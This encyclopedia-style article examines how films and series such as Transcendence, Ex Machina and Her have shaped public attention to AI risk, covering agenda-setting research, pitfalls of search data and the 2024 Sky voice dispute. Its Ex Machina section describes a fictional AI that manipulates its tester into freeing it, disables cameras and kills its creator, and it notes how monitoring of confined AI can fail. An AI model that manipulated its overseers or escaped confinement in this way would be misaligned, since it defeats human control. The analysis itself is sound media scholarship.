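# Films and television as drivers of public attention to AI risk since 2014

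## How a film or series can draw attention to a risk

Since 2014, films and television series about artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly come out when public concern about it was rising. They include feature films such as *Ex Machina* (2014) and documentaries such as *Coded Bias* (2020) and *The AI Doc* (2026). *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short about autonomous weapons, is an advocacy film, one that its makers or promoters use to change opinion, law or behaviour. Journalists, campaigners and officials have credited some of these works with causing an attention peak, a short period in which searches, news stories or poll answers about a subject rise well above their usual level. These claims are hard to check because a film that opens in the same month as a burst of news may have caused the burst, benefited from it, or had nothing to do with it.

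### What "AI risk" covers

The term "AI risk" covers harms that have little in common. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence, grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. A cruder division is more useful for judging films.

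Present-day harms are damage from AI already in use, such as biased face recognition, surveillance or deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, voices or videos). Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, although systematic figures on how often it happens are scarce.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss of control must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining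 control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and adds that even irreversible cases would vary in severity and would not all end in extinction.

A film can raise attention to one kind of AI risk without raising attention to another. For example, a documentary on face recognition may lead to a month of news stories about policing but none about AI systems escaping human control. A graph of searches for "AI" will not show which risk drew the attention.

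### From the screen to the public

The simplest way a film or series can draw attention to a risk is by prompting news coverage. Editors want a reason to run a story now, which journalists call a news peg, and a premiere provides one. A researcher who has warned of a danger for years can then place an opinion piece about it, and a science reporter can ask experts whether the plot could really happen. This can work even if the film is bad or persuades nobody, and most people who read the coverage may never see the film.

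Such coverage can have an effect that communication researchers call agenda-setting, which is the influence of media on which subjects people think about, as distinct from what they think of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the theory in their 1972 article "The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media". As Weiss (2009) recounts in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, during the 1968 presidential campaign they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on, and compared the answers with the newspapers, magazines and network news that the town's voters used. The voters' order of priorities matched the order of prominence in the news almost perfectly.

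In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies, most of which found a correlation of 0.5 or better between the media's ranking of issues and the public's (1 would be a perfect match). Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) are more guarded, calling the evidence mixed but supportive on the whole, especially for issues that do not touch most people's lives directly, such as foreign policy. Loss-of-control risk is that sort of issue for most people, who know of it only through media, so one would expect coverage to matter a good deal. But the amount of coverage is not enough by itself. McCombs cites the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which American news organisations covered relentlessly but which the public declined to treat as a test of the president's performance. Nearly all of this research concerns news, so it supports the claim that a film can set an agenda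 through the stories written about it, but provides much less evidence about the film's own effect on its audience.

A film can also supply a shared picture or word for a risk. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) names HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the defence system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. A columnist who writes "Skynet" can skip a paragraph of explanation, but also reminds readers of everything else they remember about Skynet. Writers have used novels in the same way. In a piece published after his death, the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) when he raised the prospect of machines taking control, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel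 never do.

Viewers can also become absorbed in a story, which psychologists call narrative transportation and think makes the story's message more persuasive. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, built the concept on earlier work by Richard Gerrig and devised a questionnaire to measure it, with items on attention, emotion and mental imagery. In their first three experiments, people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. A fourth experiment used reading instructions to vary absorption, and agreement with the story fell when absorption did.

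Green and Brock's explanation is that disbelieving takes effort, and an absorbed reader lacks the attention and the desire to question the story. They also found that labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. This finding is the most relevant to films about AI because it suggests how an audience can unwittingly come to use fictional evidence, treating an invented story as if it showed what is likely to happen. However, the experiments used written texts, and Green and Appel (2024) claim only that people are changed "at least temporarily".

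Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to television and film slowly shapes what viewers believe the world is like. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976, based on research on television violence. Gerbner's team recorded a week of American network drama every year and counted what was in it, then asked light and heavy viewers about the real world. According to *Audience Research*, from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, crime was at least ten times as common in prime time as in life, and heavy viewers tended to hold exaggerated beliefs about the amount of violence in society. Some later studies failed to reproduce such results, but the effect across the literature is small and consistent.

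Cultivation theory concerns the combined effect of everything people watch over years, so it is a mistake to use it, as people often do, to explain the impact of a single film. Its proponents expected this long-term viewing to stabilize beliefs more than change them. The theory cannot account for a jump in searches on an opening weekend, but it might help explain why the audience already pictured hostile machines before seeing the film.

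Finally, a film may influence policy without a peak in public attention if it makes a single minister or president uneasy. Some accounts say this happened with President Joe Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film in 2023. Search data don't capture such an event, so the evidence is limited to what the viewer or the viewer's aides later chose to tell people.

### When the news comes first

In all of these routes a film influences the public, but public attention also influences which films get made. Studios, streaming services and documentary funders follow the news and commission films about subjects already in it. Because of this reverse influence, a film about AI and a great deal of public talk about AI appear close together in time, and a careless observer concludes that the film caused the talk.

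Agenda-setting researchers faced the same problem early on, when they asked who sets the media's agenda if the media set the public's. Weiss reports the argument that news organisations use ratings and market research to give audiences what they already want. Film producers have at least as strong a reason to do so, because they have more money at stake on each title. The Museum of Broadcast Communications makes a related point about television drama, which has to fit what most people already take for granted to win an enormous audience.

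A feature film can take years to go from pitch to release, so a film that opens during one peak in public attention may have been commissioned because of the previous one. Researchers therefore need the commissioning date, which trade papers often report, as well as the release date. A film commissioned because of earlier headlines can still give editors a reason to run new stories about the risk when it comes out.

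### What searches, story counts and polls measure

Claims about attention usually rest on one of three kinds of number, and each measures something narrower than "concern".

Polls come closest to measuring public attention. Gallup has long asked, "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" Agenda-setting researchers have relied on this question because it measures which subjects come to mind unprompted. A question such as "How worried are you about AI?" measures an attitude, and it prompts respondents to think about AI. Pollsters often leave months between rounds of either kind of question, so they can miss a peak in attention that lasts two weeks.

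Counts of news stories measure what editors published, whether or not anybody read it. A raw count of articles that mention AI also includes reviews of the film itself. Content analysis, in which researchers count features of texts or images according to fixed coding rules, better shows what the coverage was about. Brewer and colleagues coded American news about AI from March to October 2020. They found that 55% of it presented the technology as a source of social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box of uncontrollable or catastrophic effects.

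Search data are the fastest and cheapest of the three, and the easiest to misread. They usually come from Google Trends, a public tool that charts the popularity of a search over time. Google says it takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a given phrase by all searches in that place and period, and rescales the results from 0 to 100. The highest point on the graph always scores 100, even if it represents few searches. The Google News Initiative warns in its training material for journalists that a falling line doesn't necessarily mean fewer searches, because the phrase may only have become less popular relative to others. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, which can produce false spikes for rare phrases. A real spike shows that many people were searching, but not why.

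When a film prompts people to search for a phrase, they are often looking for information about the film itself. Suppose a studio releases a thriller called *Rogue AI*. Before the release, 10 in every million searches contain the words "rogue AI", and all come from people curious about the danger. The table shows searches for the phrase over the next two months.

| Week | About the danger, per million | About the film, per million | Index for the phrase | Index without the film |
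|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 10 | 0 | 5 | 83 |
| Release week | 12 | 188 | 100 | 100 |
| One week later | 11 | 49 | 30 | 92 |
| Two months later | 10 | 10 | 10 | 83 |

The index for the phrase rises from 5 to 100, but searches about the danger rise only from 10 to 12 per million. The rest of the increase comes from people looking for cinema times and the lead actor's name. The last row is even more misleading. Two months later, the index is still double its old level, which looks like a lasting change in public awareness, but searches about the danger are back to 10 per million.

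The choice of dates can also mislead, because a longer time range can move the score of 100 to a different week, as the Google News Initiative shows. If a real accident later pushes "rogue AI" to 2,000 searches per million, a graph that covers both events will show the accident at 100 and the film's release week at 10.

Researchers can correct for some of this. Google recommends charting a "topic", which groups different spellings and names for the same thing, instead of a literal "term". That should help to separate a film from its subject, but it relies on Google's software to interpret ambiguous queries correctly. Researchers can also remove searches that contain a word associated with the film. A team studying searches about suicide in 2017 dropped every phrase that also contained "squad", because of the superhero film *Suicide Squad* (2016). *Suicide-Related Internet Searches During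 the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* applied the same filter to searches from as late as July 2020. The filter works because the title has a second, distinctive word, so it would not work for a film like *Her*.

### Four questions for judging a case

A 2017 study of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a teenager's suicide, is a useful model for studying films about AI. According to San Diego State University's *Netflix's '13 Reasons Why' Linked to Suicidal Thoughts* (2017), John Ayers and colleagues used past search trends to forecast how often Americans would have searched about suicide without the series. Over 19 days, actual searches were 19% higher than forecast, a difference of 900,000 to 1.5 million. Few claims about AI films rest on such careful evidence.

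1. **Did attention rise after the release, and not before it?** A rise that was already under way points to some other cause. The clock should start with the first trailer or festival screening if that drew notice, and the comparison should be with a forecast or at least with several ordinary months, since attention to AI has often been climbing anyway.

2. **Is there a documented link from the film to a person or a text?** An opinion piece that opens with the film is good evidence that it served as a peg. So is a legislator who cites it in a debate. An aide's recollection months later is weaker, and a distributor's boast about impact is weaker again, because the distributor has something to sell.

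3. **What else happened at the time?** A product launch, a scandal or an open letter from scientists can move searches, headlines and politicians all at once. Weiss credits Everett Rogers and James Dearing with this point: an event such as an earthquake can put the same issue at the top of the media's, the public's and the government's lists without any of them influencing the others. Even the forecast method offers no protection here, since it attributes to the film whatever else was new that month.

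4. **Did the effect last?** Searches nearly always fall back within weeks, so a return to normal does not prove that nothing happened. Something may persist elsewhere, in a statute, a new organisation or a word that journalists go on using. It is worth checking more than one measure, because they can point in opposite directions. After the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, as the review *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* records, Google searches about suicide went up while conversations with an American crisis text line went down. After the second season, which followed a campaign encouraging viewers to seek help, those conversations rose markedly.

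## Transcendence, Ex Machina and the warnings of 2014 and 2015

Five films about intelligent machines had wide cinema releases between April 2014 and July 2015, while scientists and technology executives repeatedly warned the public that such machines might be dangerous. *Her*, a love story about a man and his operating system, had opened in December 2013. The best-documented link between a film and a warning is from the start of this period, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists began an article by mentioning the Johnny Depp thriller *Transcendence*.

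Film dates in the table are for the United States unless marked.

| Date | Films | Warnings and other events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | | Google buys the AI company DeepMind |
| 18 April 2014 | *Transcendence* | |
| By 22 April 2014 | | Hawking and three co-authors publish their article in the Huffington Post |
| 1 May 2014 | | A version appears in The Independent |
| 17 June 2014 | | Elon Musk mentions *The Terminator* on CNBC |
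| 2 August 2014 | | Musk recommends Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | | Musk speaks of "summoning the demon" |
| December 2014 | *Ex Machina* (London preview, 16 December) | Hawking's BBC interview |
| January 2015 | *Ex Machina* (UK release, 21 January) | First open letter from the Future of Life Institute |
| March 2015 | *Chappie* | |
| 10 April 2015 | *Ex Machina* | |
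| May 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | |
| July 2015 | *Terminator Genisys* | Second open letter, on autonomous weapons |

*Chappie*, *Age of Ultron* and *Terminator Genisys* opened after all the warnings of 2014 and the first open letter, so they cannot have prompted any of these. Only the second letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, came after the films, and Hawking and his co-authors had raised that subject more than a year earlier. Although *Age of Ultron* took about $1.4 billion worldwide, far more than the other four films combined, it came too late to start this debate.

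### The op-ed that opened with Transcendence

In *Transcendence*, anti-technology terrorists fatally poison an AI researcher, played by Depp, and his wife uploads his mind to a quantum computer. The uploaded man connects himself to the internet, makes great advances in medicine and nanotechnology, and starts to control people through particles in their bodies. The film cost at least $100 million and took $103 million worldwide, a heavy loss after cinemas kept their share. It opened fourth at the North American box office with $10.9 million, and only 19% of the reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Any effect it had on public debate probably didn't come from winning over its audience.

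One such route was an opinion piece that Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) published on the Huffington Post within days of the premiere of Transcendence. Hawking's co-authors were Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. On 1 May Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published a version in the British newspaper The Independent, under a headline that began with Hawking's name and the film's title.

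The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* takes very little from *Transcendence*. It begins by noting that the film is in cinemas, which makes it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", and says that this would be a mistake, potentially "our worst mistake in history". The film is therefore introduced as a reason readers might not take the subject seriously. The article returns to it once, to say that a sudden leap in machine intelligence might happen differently from the way it does on screen, and that "transcendence" is the film's word for what the writer Vernor Vinge called a singularity. It does not discuss uploaded minds, nanoparticles or terrorists.

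Their own argument starts from recent progress, such as self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistant Siri. They expect later achievements to dwarf these, because no physical law prevents a machine from computing better than a human brain. They then borrow the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 idea that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. Such a system might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They write that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can.

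They also name nearer dangers, including autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, but their main complaint is neglect. They think humanity is responding to AI roughly as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and it had simply offered to leave the lights on. They name four non-profit institutes as the main places where serious research was going on. One was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded that winter but did not incorporate until late May. The note on Tegmark beneath the article does not mention his role in the institute.

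*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes how the op-ed came about. Tegmark had made a New Year's resolution for 2014 to stop complaining about the world's problems unless he had thought about what he could do himself. He and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, recruited co-founders for an institute and held brainstorming meetings at their house. Wilczek suggested writing an op-ed to make the issue harder to ignore, and Tegmark then approached Russell, whom he had not met, and Hawking. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down. Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, moved it to the top of the front page.

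On this account the film gave the authors only a weak news peg, since the newspapers they tried first did not publish the op-ed. Seven weeks before *Transcendence* opened, Russell had already told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the risks of AI required attention now (GiveWell, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). He said colleagues neglected these risks because the idea had for years belonged to science fiction and a fringe of the field, and some people still did not regard it as serious. The op-ed's opening lines answer that objection. Russell later said that some of the film's technical details were a non-starter but that its basic premise, superhuman AI, was quite possible.

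### How the press reported it

Journalists gave the film a larger role than Hawking and his co-authors had. UPI's *Stephen Hawking* (3 May 2014) describes the article as "inspired by" *Transcendence*. In TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, the writer could not tell whether Hawking had enjoyed the film but was certain it had "got him thinking". Neither report gives evidence of this influence, which does not fit Tegmark's account that Hawking joined a project others had already begun.

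Coverage also changed the op-ed's warning. The op-ed said that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines could be the worst mistake in history, but io9's headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, applied the phrase to AI itself. TechRadar's headline presented Siri as a threat, although the op-ed had listed it only as an early and modest achievement. Wei quoted the Huffington Post version in a blog post titled *We should take Skynet seriously*, a reference to the *Terminator* films. All three news headlines credited Hawking alone, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four authors.

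Tegmark writes that the Huffington Post's front page "triggered a wave of media coverage" that lasted for the rest of the year. The documents support only the smaller claim that the op-ed quickly led to a number of stories, several of which mentioned the film. Tegmark organised the campaign and had reason to think well of it. He gives no count of articles before and after the op-ed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the year's coverage would have appeared anyway.

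### Musk's remarks and Hawking's interview

The next prominent warning came from Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014), a report for the magazine Entrepreneur, dates it to a CNBC interview on 17 June. Musk was explaining why he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he said he wanted to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology rather than make a return. When an interviewer asked how it was dangerous, he replied that "there have been movies about this, you know, like 'Terminator'".

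Musk was using *The Terminator* to illustrate a worry he already had. As an investor in DeepMind, he had been following the technology since before the release of *Transcendence*, in which he appears as himself in the audience at a conference. But the press kept repeating the film reference after his explanation had dropped out of the coverage. In Weiss's headline, Musk says he fears a "Terminator"-like catastrophe, and Fortune (2017) was still quoting the line three years later when he posted about AI on Twitter. A commenter on LessWrong thought Skynet was an unreasonable picture of what might go wrong, but didn't blame Musk for using it, reasoning that an inaccurate but familiar example is often the easiest way to lead people to an idea.

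On 2 August, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in a tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. The book, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what might happen once machines surpass human intelligence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that Musk also recommended James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*.

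Press coverage brought films back into the discussion. In early October, Musk spoke of AI that might improve itself recursively while pursuing a goal harmful to people. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, opened his story on these remarks with HAL 9000, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix*, all then at least 15 years old. Geier did not need a new release because he could count on readers to remember the old ones.

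Later that month Musk spoke at MIT for an hour about space. Tegmark, who was there, recalls that a student asked an off-topic question about AI at the end, and that most media reported only Musk's phrase about summoning a demon. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose advisory board Musk had joined, quotes more of the answer. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon he summons.

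Hawking's next warning came in December, again independently of any film, when he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Edge's *Book excerpt* (2016) repeated the line 14 months later. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* explains that the interview covered many subjects, including the new predictive software that helped him communicate, and that his remarks on AI were enough to revive the debate. A famous person could therefore make headlines about AI in 2014 without a film in cinemas, which suggests that Hawking's name drew more attention to the April op-ed than *Transcendence* did.

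### Ex Machina and the tester who lets the machine out

*Ex Machina*, which Alex Garland wrote and directed, cost $15 million and took $38 million worldwide. Its story comes much closer to a question that AI researchers ask. Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its chief executive, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava lives behind locked doors. She cuts the power to disable Nathan's cameras, warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar, and lets Caleb believe she is falling in love with him.

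Nathan then reveals that he was really testing whether Ava could manipulate Caleb into helping her escape, and that he chose Caleb for his emotional profile. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava walks out, leaving Caleb locked inside.

The plot depends on a weakness in testing confined AI systems. Someone has to interact with the system to learn what it can do, and the system may manipulate that person into helping it escape. Hawking and his co-authors described the same ability when they wrote of machines "out-manipulating human leaders". The film also shows why monitoring the tests may not be enough, since Nathan observes and understands the manipulation but still assumes he has time to intervene.

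Garland had help from researchers. He was reading about machine consciousness to argue with a friend when he came across a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. In Imperial's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina" Sci-Fi film*, he credits the book with crystallising his thinking. He sent the script to Shanahan and a few others. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an interview from the week of the American release, he says that one of these readers pointed out that a proper Turing test is blind, meaning the judge must not know which answers come from the machine. Garland therefore wrote a speech explaining that Ava's test goes further, because Caleb can see that she is a robot and must still decide whether she is conscious.

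In Smith's *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, Shanahan says that his influence came mainly through the book and that he changed only tiny things in the script. He also says that the release, a typical news peg, brought special screenings, panel discussions and numerous media interviews, which he used to talk to the public about AI. He didn't use them to sound an alarm. LAist's *Cognitive robotics mastermind inspired 'Ex Machina' film* reports that at the American release he emphasised that such discussions were highly theoretical.

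Other academics admired the film mostly for its treatment of consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth praised its intellectual seriousness in New Scientist, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was the best exploration so far of whether a computer could have the morally relevant powers of a person. The technology commentator Azeem Azhar instead read the film as a pessimistic story in line with Bostrom's warning about how hard it would be to control a machine that plans strategically.

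Garland rejected that reading, or at least did not intend it. When Scientific American's interviewer suggested that the film shows people failing to control AI, he answered that people should not try to control a sentient machine, because it would have rights. He made the same objection to the open letter of January 2015, which he took as promising that AIs would do what people want. He accepted that AI is potentially dangerous, as nuclear power is, but disliked blanket alarm. Tegmark, by contrast, treats consciousness as irrelevant to AI risk in *Life 3.0*, because what a machine does will affect people and what it feels will not. *Ex Machina* can still illustrate his argument, since Ava's escape would work equally well if she felt nothing.

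### The open letters

Tegmark's institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Leading AI researchers attended, but journalists were not allowed in. Almost everyone there signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Musk promised $10 million for such research, and on 11 January he tweeted a link to the letter, which eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures. *Ex Machina* opened in Britain on 21 January.

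The two events were close in time, but neither caused the other. The organisers had spent most of 2014 preparing the conference, and Garland had finished his film. Shanahan was involved in both, and sat on the conference's superintelligence panel with Musk and Bostrom 17 days before the film's British release. Russell had already named him to GiveWell as someone to consult on AI risk. The film and the letter both drew on a small group of researchers who had been discussing these questions for years.

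According to Tegmark, the most alarming word in the letter was "pitfalls", but newspapers illustrated their stories with Terminators and wrote of a robot uprising. Pranksters signed the letter as HAL 9000 and Skynet. Tegmark mentions "hundreds of articles" about the letter, more coverage than is on record for the release of *Ex Machina*. Older films shaped how the press presented the letter, although no new film had prompted it.

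### Thirty years of The New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) has the best numbers on attention in these years. Ethan Fast, of Stanford University, and Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft, searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence, AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it contained. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each concern.

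The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had risen to more than three times its 1980s level. But coverage did not become more pessimistic overall. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the 30 years, and the number of both rose as coverage grew.

Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before *Transcendence*, which weakens the case that the films drove the increase. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the climb followed a revival of neural networks (the technique now known as deep learning) and a front-page story about a panel of AI scientists, co-chaired by Horvitz, that met at Asilomar, California. Their examples of fear of losing control of AI include a 2009 article about scientists debating limits on research.

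Fast and Horvitz's figures are too coarse to isolate the effect of a single film, though. They are annual, so the April op-ed, Musk's remarks and Hawking's interview all fall into one data point. The counts are also small, with only 231 mentions of loss of control marked in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average. A paragraph counted if at least one of its three readers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The method also doesn't exclude film reviews, so a few reviews describing Ava's escape could noticeably raise the figure for 2015.

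The results are mixed on whether fiction was taking up more of the coverage. The newspaper's own subject keywords linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, but the workers' labels show that AI in fiction became a more common theme over time.

As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control, and ran it on Reddit posts about artificial intelligence from 2010 to 2015. The trend resembled the newspaper's, which makes it less likely that the rise only reflected editors' changing tastes, although Reddit users could have been discussing films too.

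*Ex Machina* appears most clearly in the study's vocabulary. Fast and Horvitz define loss of control as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and give "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. Within about 20 months of the small film's British release, the two computer scientists were using it as a standard example, alongside one that had been famous for three decades. This shows that the film gave researchers a label for the risk, but not that more people were worried.

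### Other explanations for the rise

The script of *Transcendence* was on a well-known list of unproduced screenplays in 2012, and filming began in June 2013. *Ex Machina* began shooting the following month. Both films were under way before Google bought DeepMind, Tegmark founded his institute and Bostrom's book came out, so studios could not have made them in response to the warnings.

Films and warnings may instead have had causes in common. One was the progress in AI since about 2009 and the ideas researchers were publishing about it. Garland suggested another. He suspected that the "current rash of AI movies" reflected anxiety about surveillance and had nothing to do with AI. While he was raising money for *Ex Machina*, one person accepted the walking, talking robot but doubted that audiences would believe a mobile phone could collect so much data about its owner. Then, during production,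 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. If Garland is right, some of the interest in these films came from concern about a present-day harm rather than about losing control of machines.

Investment in AI companies also drew attention. Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind, according to Tegmark. When he visited DeepMind's offices that January, he left feeling that the company could really succeed in "solving intelligence". The purchase made advanced AI look like a near-term business. Musk made his *Terminator* remark on CNBC after the interviewer asked about his recent investment in Vicarious.

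People who later explained the change tended to credit campaigners and authors. Tegmark lists his op-ed, Musk, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates and Bostrom's book. Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, a Wall Street Journal review of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, says that the idea of dangerous AI gained credence partly because of Tegmark. Such accounts have a bias, since a book reviewer naturally thinks of authors. But they fit the order of events, because most of the warnings came from people who had an investment, a book or an institute before they had a film to cite.

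## Her and the debate over AI companions and voices

Spike Jonze's *Her* opened widely in American cinemas on 10 January 2014, three months before *Transcendence*. Its best-documented effect on public discussion of AI came ten years later, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, demonstrated a talking chatbot and its chief executive invited comparison with the film.

Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) writes personal letters for strangers and keeps putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys an operating system that names itself Samantha and speaks in Scarlett Johansson's voice, and the two fall in love. She gets a publisher to accept a book of his letters before she tells him about it. He panics when she briefly goes offline. Then he learns that she is talking to thousands of other people and loves hundreds of them. Finally, all the operating systems leave for a place she says he would not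 understand.

The risk in *Her* is dependence, because Theodore arranges his emotional life around a product that outgrows him and leaves. He ends up heartbroken, but nobody dies and no machine threatens anyone. Under the looser official definitions, this might even count as loss of control, since the owners can no longer direct the systems they bought.

### What reviewers made of it in 2014

Several critics liked the film because it was not a warning. Paste praised Jonze for avoiding another cautionary tale of technology run amok. The reviewer in Grantland's *Boy Uploads Girl* thought that Stanley Kubrick would have made the same premise dark, whereas Samantha fascinates Jonze and doesn't scare him. Film Comment's reviewer, in *Film of the Week*, was relieved to find no "Terrible Warning" and recommended the film as a date movie.

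Some commentators treated *Her* as a forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects people and machines to merge, compared the film's gadgets with his own predictions and thought an AI like Samantha would be believable by about 2029. The Washington Free Beacon's *‘Her’ Review* placed the film between Kurzweil's optimism and James Barrat's prediction that AI would wipe out humanity. The reviewer wrote that in Jonze's version, AI just leaves us, as everyone else we have loved has done.

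Some reviewers found *Her* disturbing, but for different reasons. A second critic at Film Comment called it a "scary, sobering parable" about loneliness. James (2014), in *Film of the week*, wrote about technology's creepy effects. Rapoport, in *The A.I. uprising will be romantic, according to Spike Jonze’s Her*, came closest to reading it as a warning about AI itself, since she found the sweetness of the romance nearly as unsettling as Skynet.

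The critic in WNYC's *A Man And His Machine, Finding Out What Love Is* was at first disappointed that Jonze had ignored the company behind Samantha, which would surely have been tracking its users' buying habits. That complaint looks stronger now than it did that winter.

### The voice called Sky

The timeline below relies mainly on OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), which the company published during the dispute and expanded three days later.

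| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | A casting agency calls for voice actors and gets over 400 submissions within a week |
| June–July 2023 | Five chosen actors record in San Francisco, including the voice of "Sky" |
| 11 September 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks Johansson to be a sixth voice; she declines a week later |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI adds the five voices to ChatGPT |
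| 10 May 2024 | Altman contacts Johansson's team again |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations; Altman posts the single word "her" |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI and Johansson's team begin discussing Sky |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI pauses Sky |
| 20 May 2024 | Johansson and Altman issue statements |

Altman had already told an audience in September 2023 that *Her* was his favourite science fiction film, according to Fortune (2024). On launch day he also compared the new model to "AI from the movies", 404 Media reported.

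Gerut wrote in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (2024) that Johansson's statement came hours after OpenAI announced the pause. According to a copy posted to an online forum, *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky*, Altman had told her he wanted her voice because it could help consumers feel comfortable and bridge the gap between technology companies and creative people. She found Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice and said her closest friends could not tell the difference. Her lawyers had asked OpenAI to explain exactly how it made the voice. Altman replied that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, whom OpenAI had cast before approaching Johansson, and apologised for not communicating better.

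Some of the press got the order of events wrong. W Magazine's *Why Scarlett Johansson Was “Shocked and Angered” by OpenAI’s Latest Voice Feature* told readers that OpenAI hired a soundalike after Johansson turned the job down. According to OpenAI's dates, the other actress had finished recording before anyone asked Johansson. That answers the charge that OpenAI replaced her with an imitator, but it doesn't show whether the people who picked the Sky voice had *Her* in mind.

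The Sky voice had been in ChatGPT for more than seven months before its resemblance to Johansson's became a scandal in May, after a more expressive demonstration and a post by Altman that alluded to *Her*. Within days the comparison had reached *Saturday Night Live*, where Johansson's husband, Colin Jost, read out a joke about it. 404 Media observed that people suddenly could talk of nothing but AI girlfriends, which had existed for years. So the product launch prompted the discussion, but a ten-year-old film shaped much of what people said.

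### What senators said, and the NO FAKES Act

The day after Johansson's statement, senators discussed the dispute with NOTUS for its article *Senators Say Scarlett Johansson’s AI Debacle Shows Why We Need New AI Laws*. Amy Klobuchar called it "another example of why we have to put rules in place" and tied it to her bills on deceptive AI material in elections. Chris Coons called it "the perfect teachable moment" for the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance. He was sponsoring the bill with Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis. Tillis called it a step in the right direction but worried about slowing American innovation.

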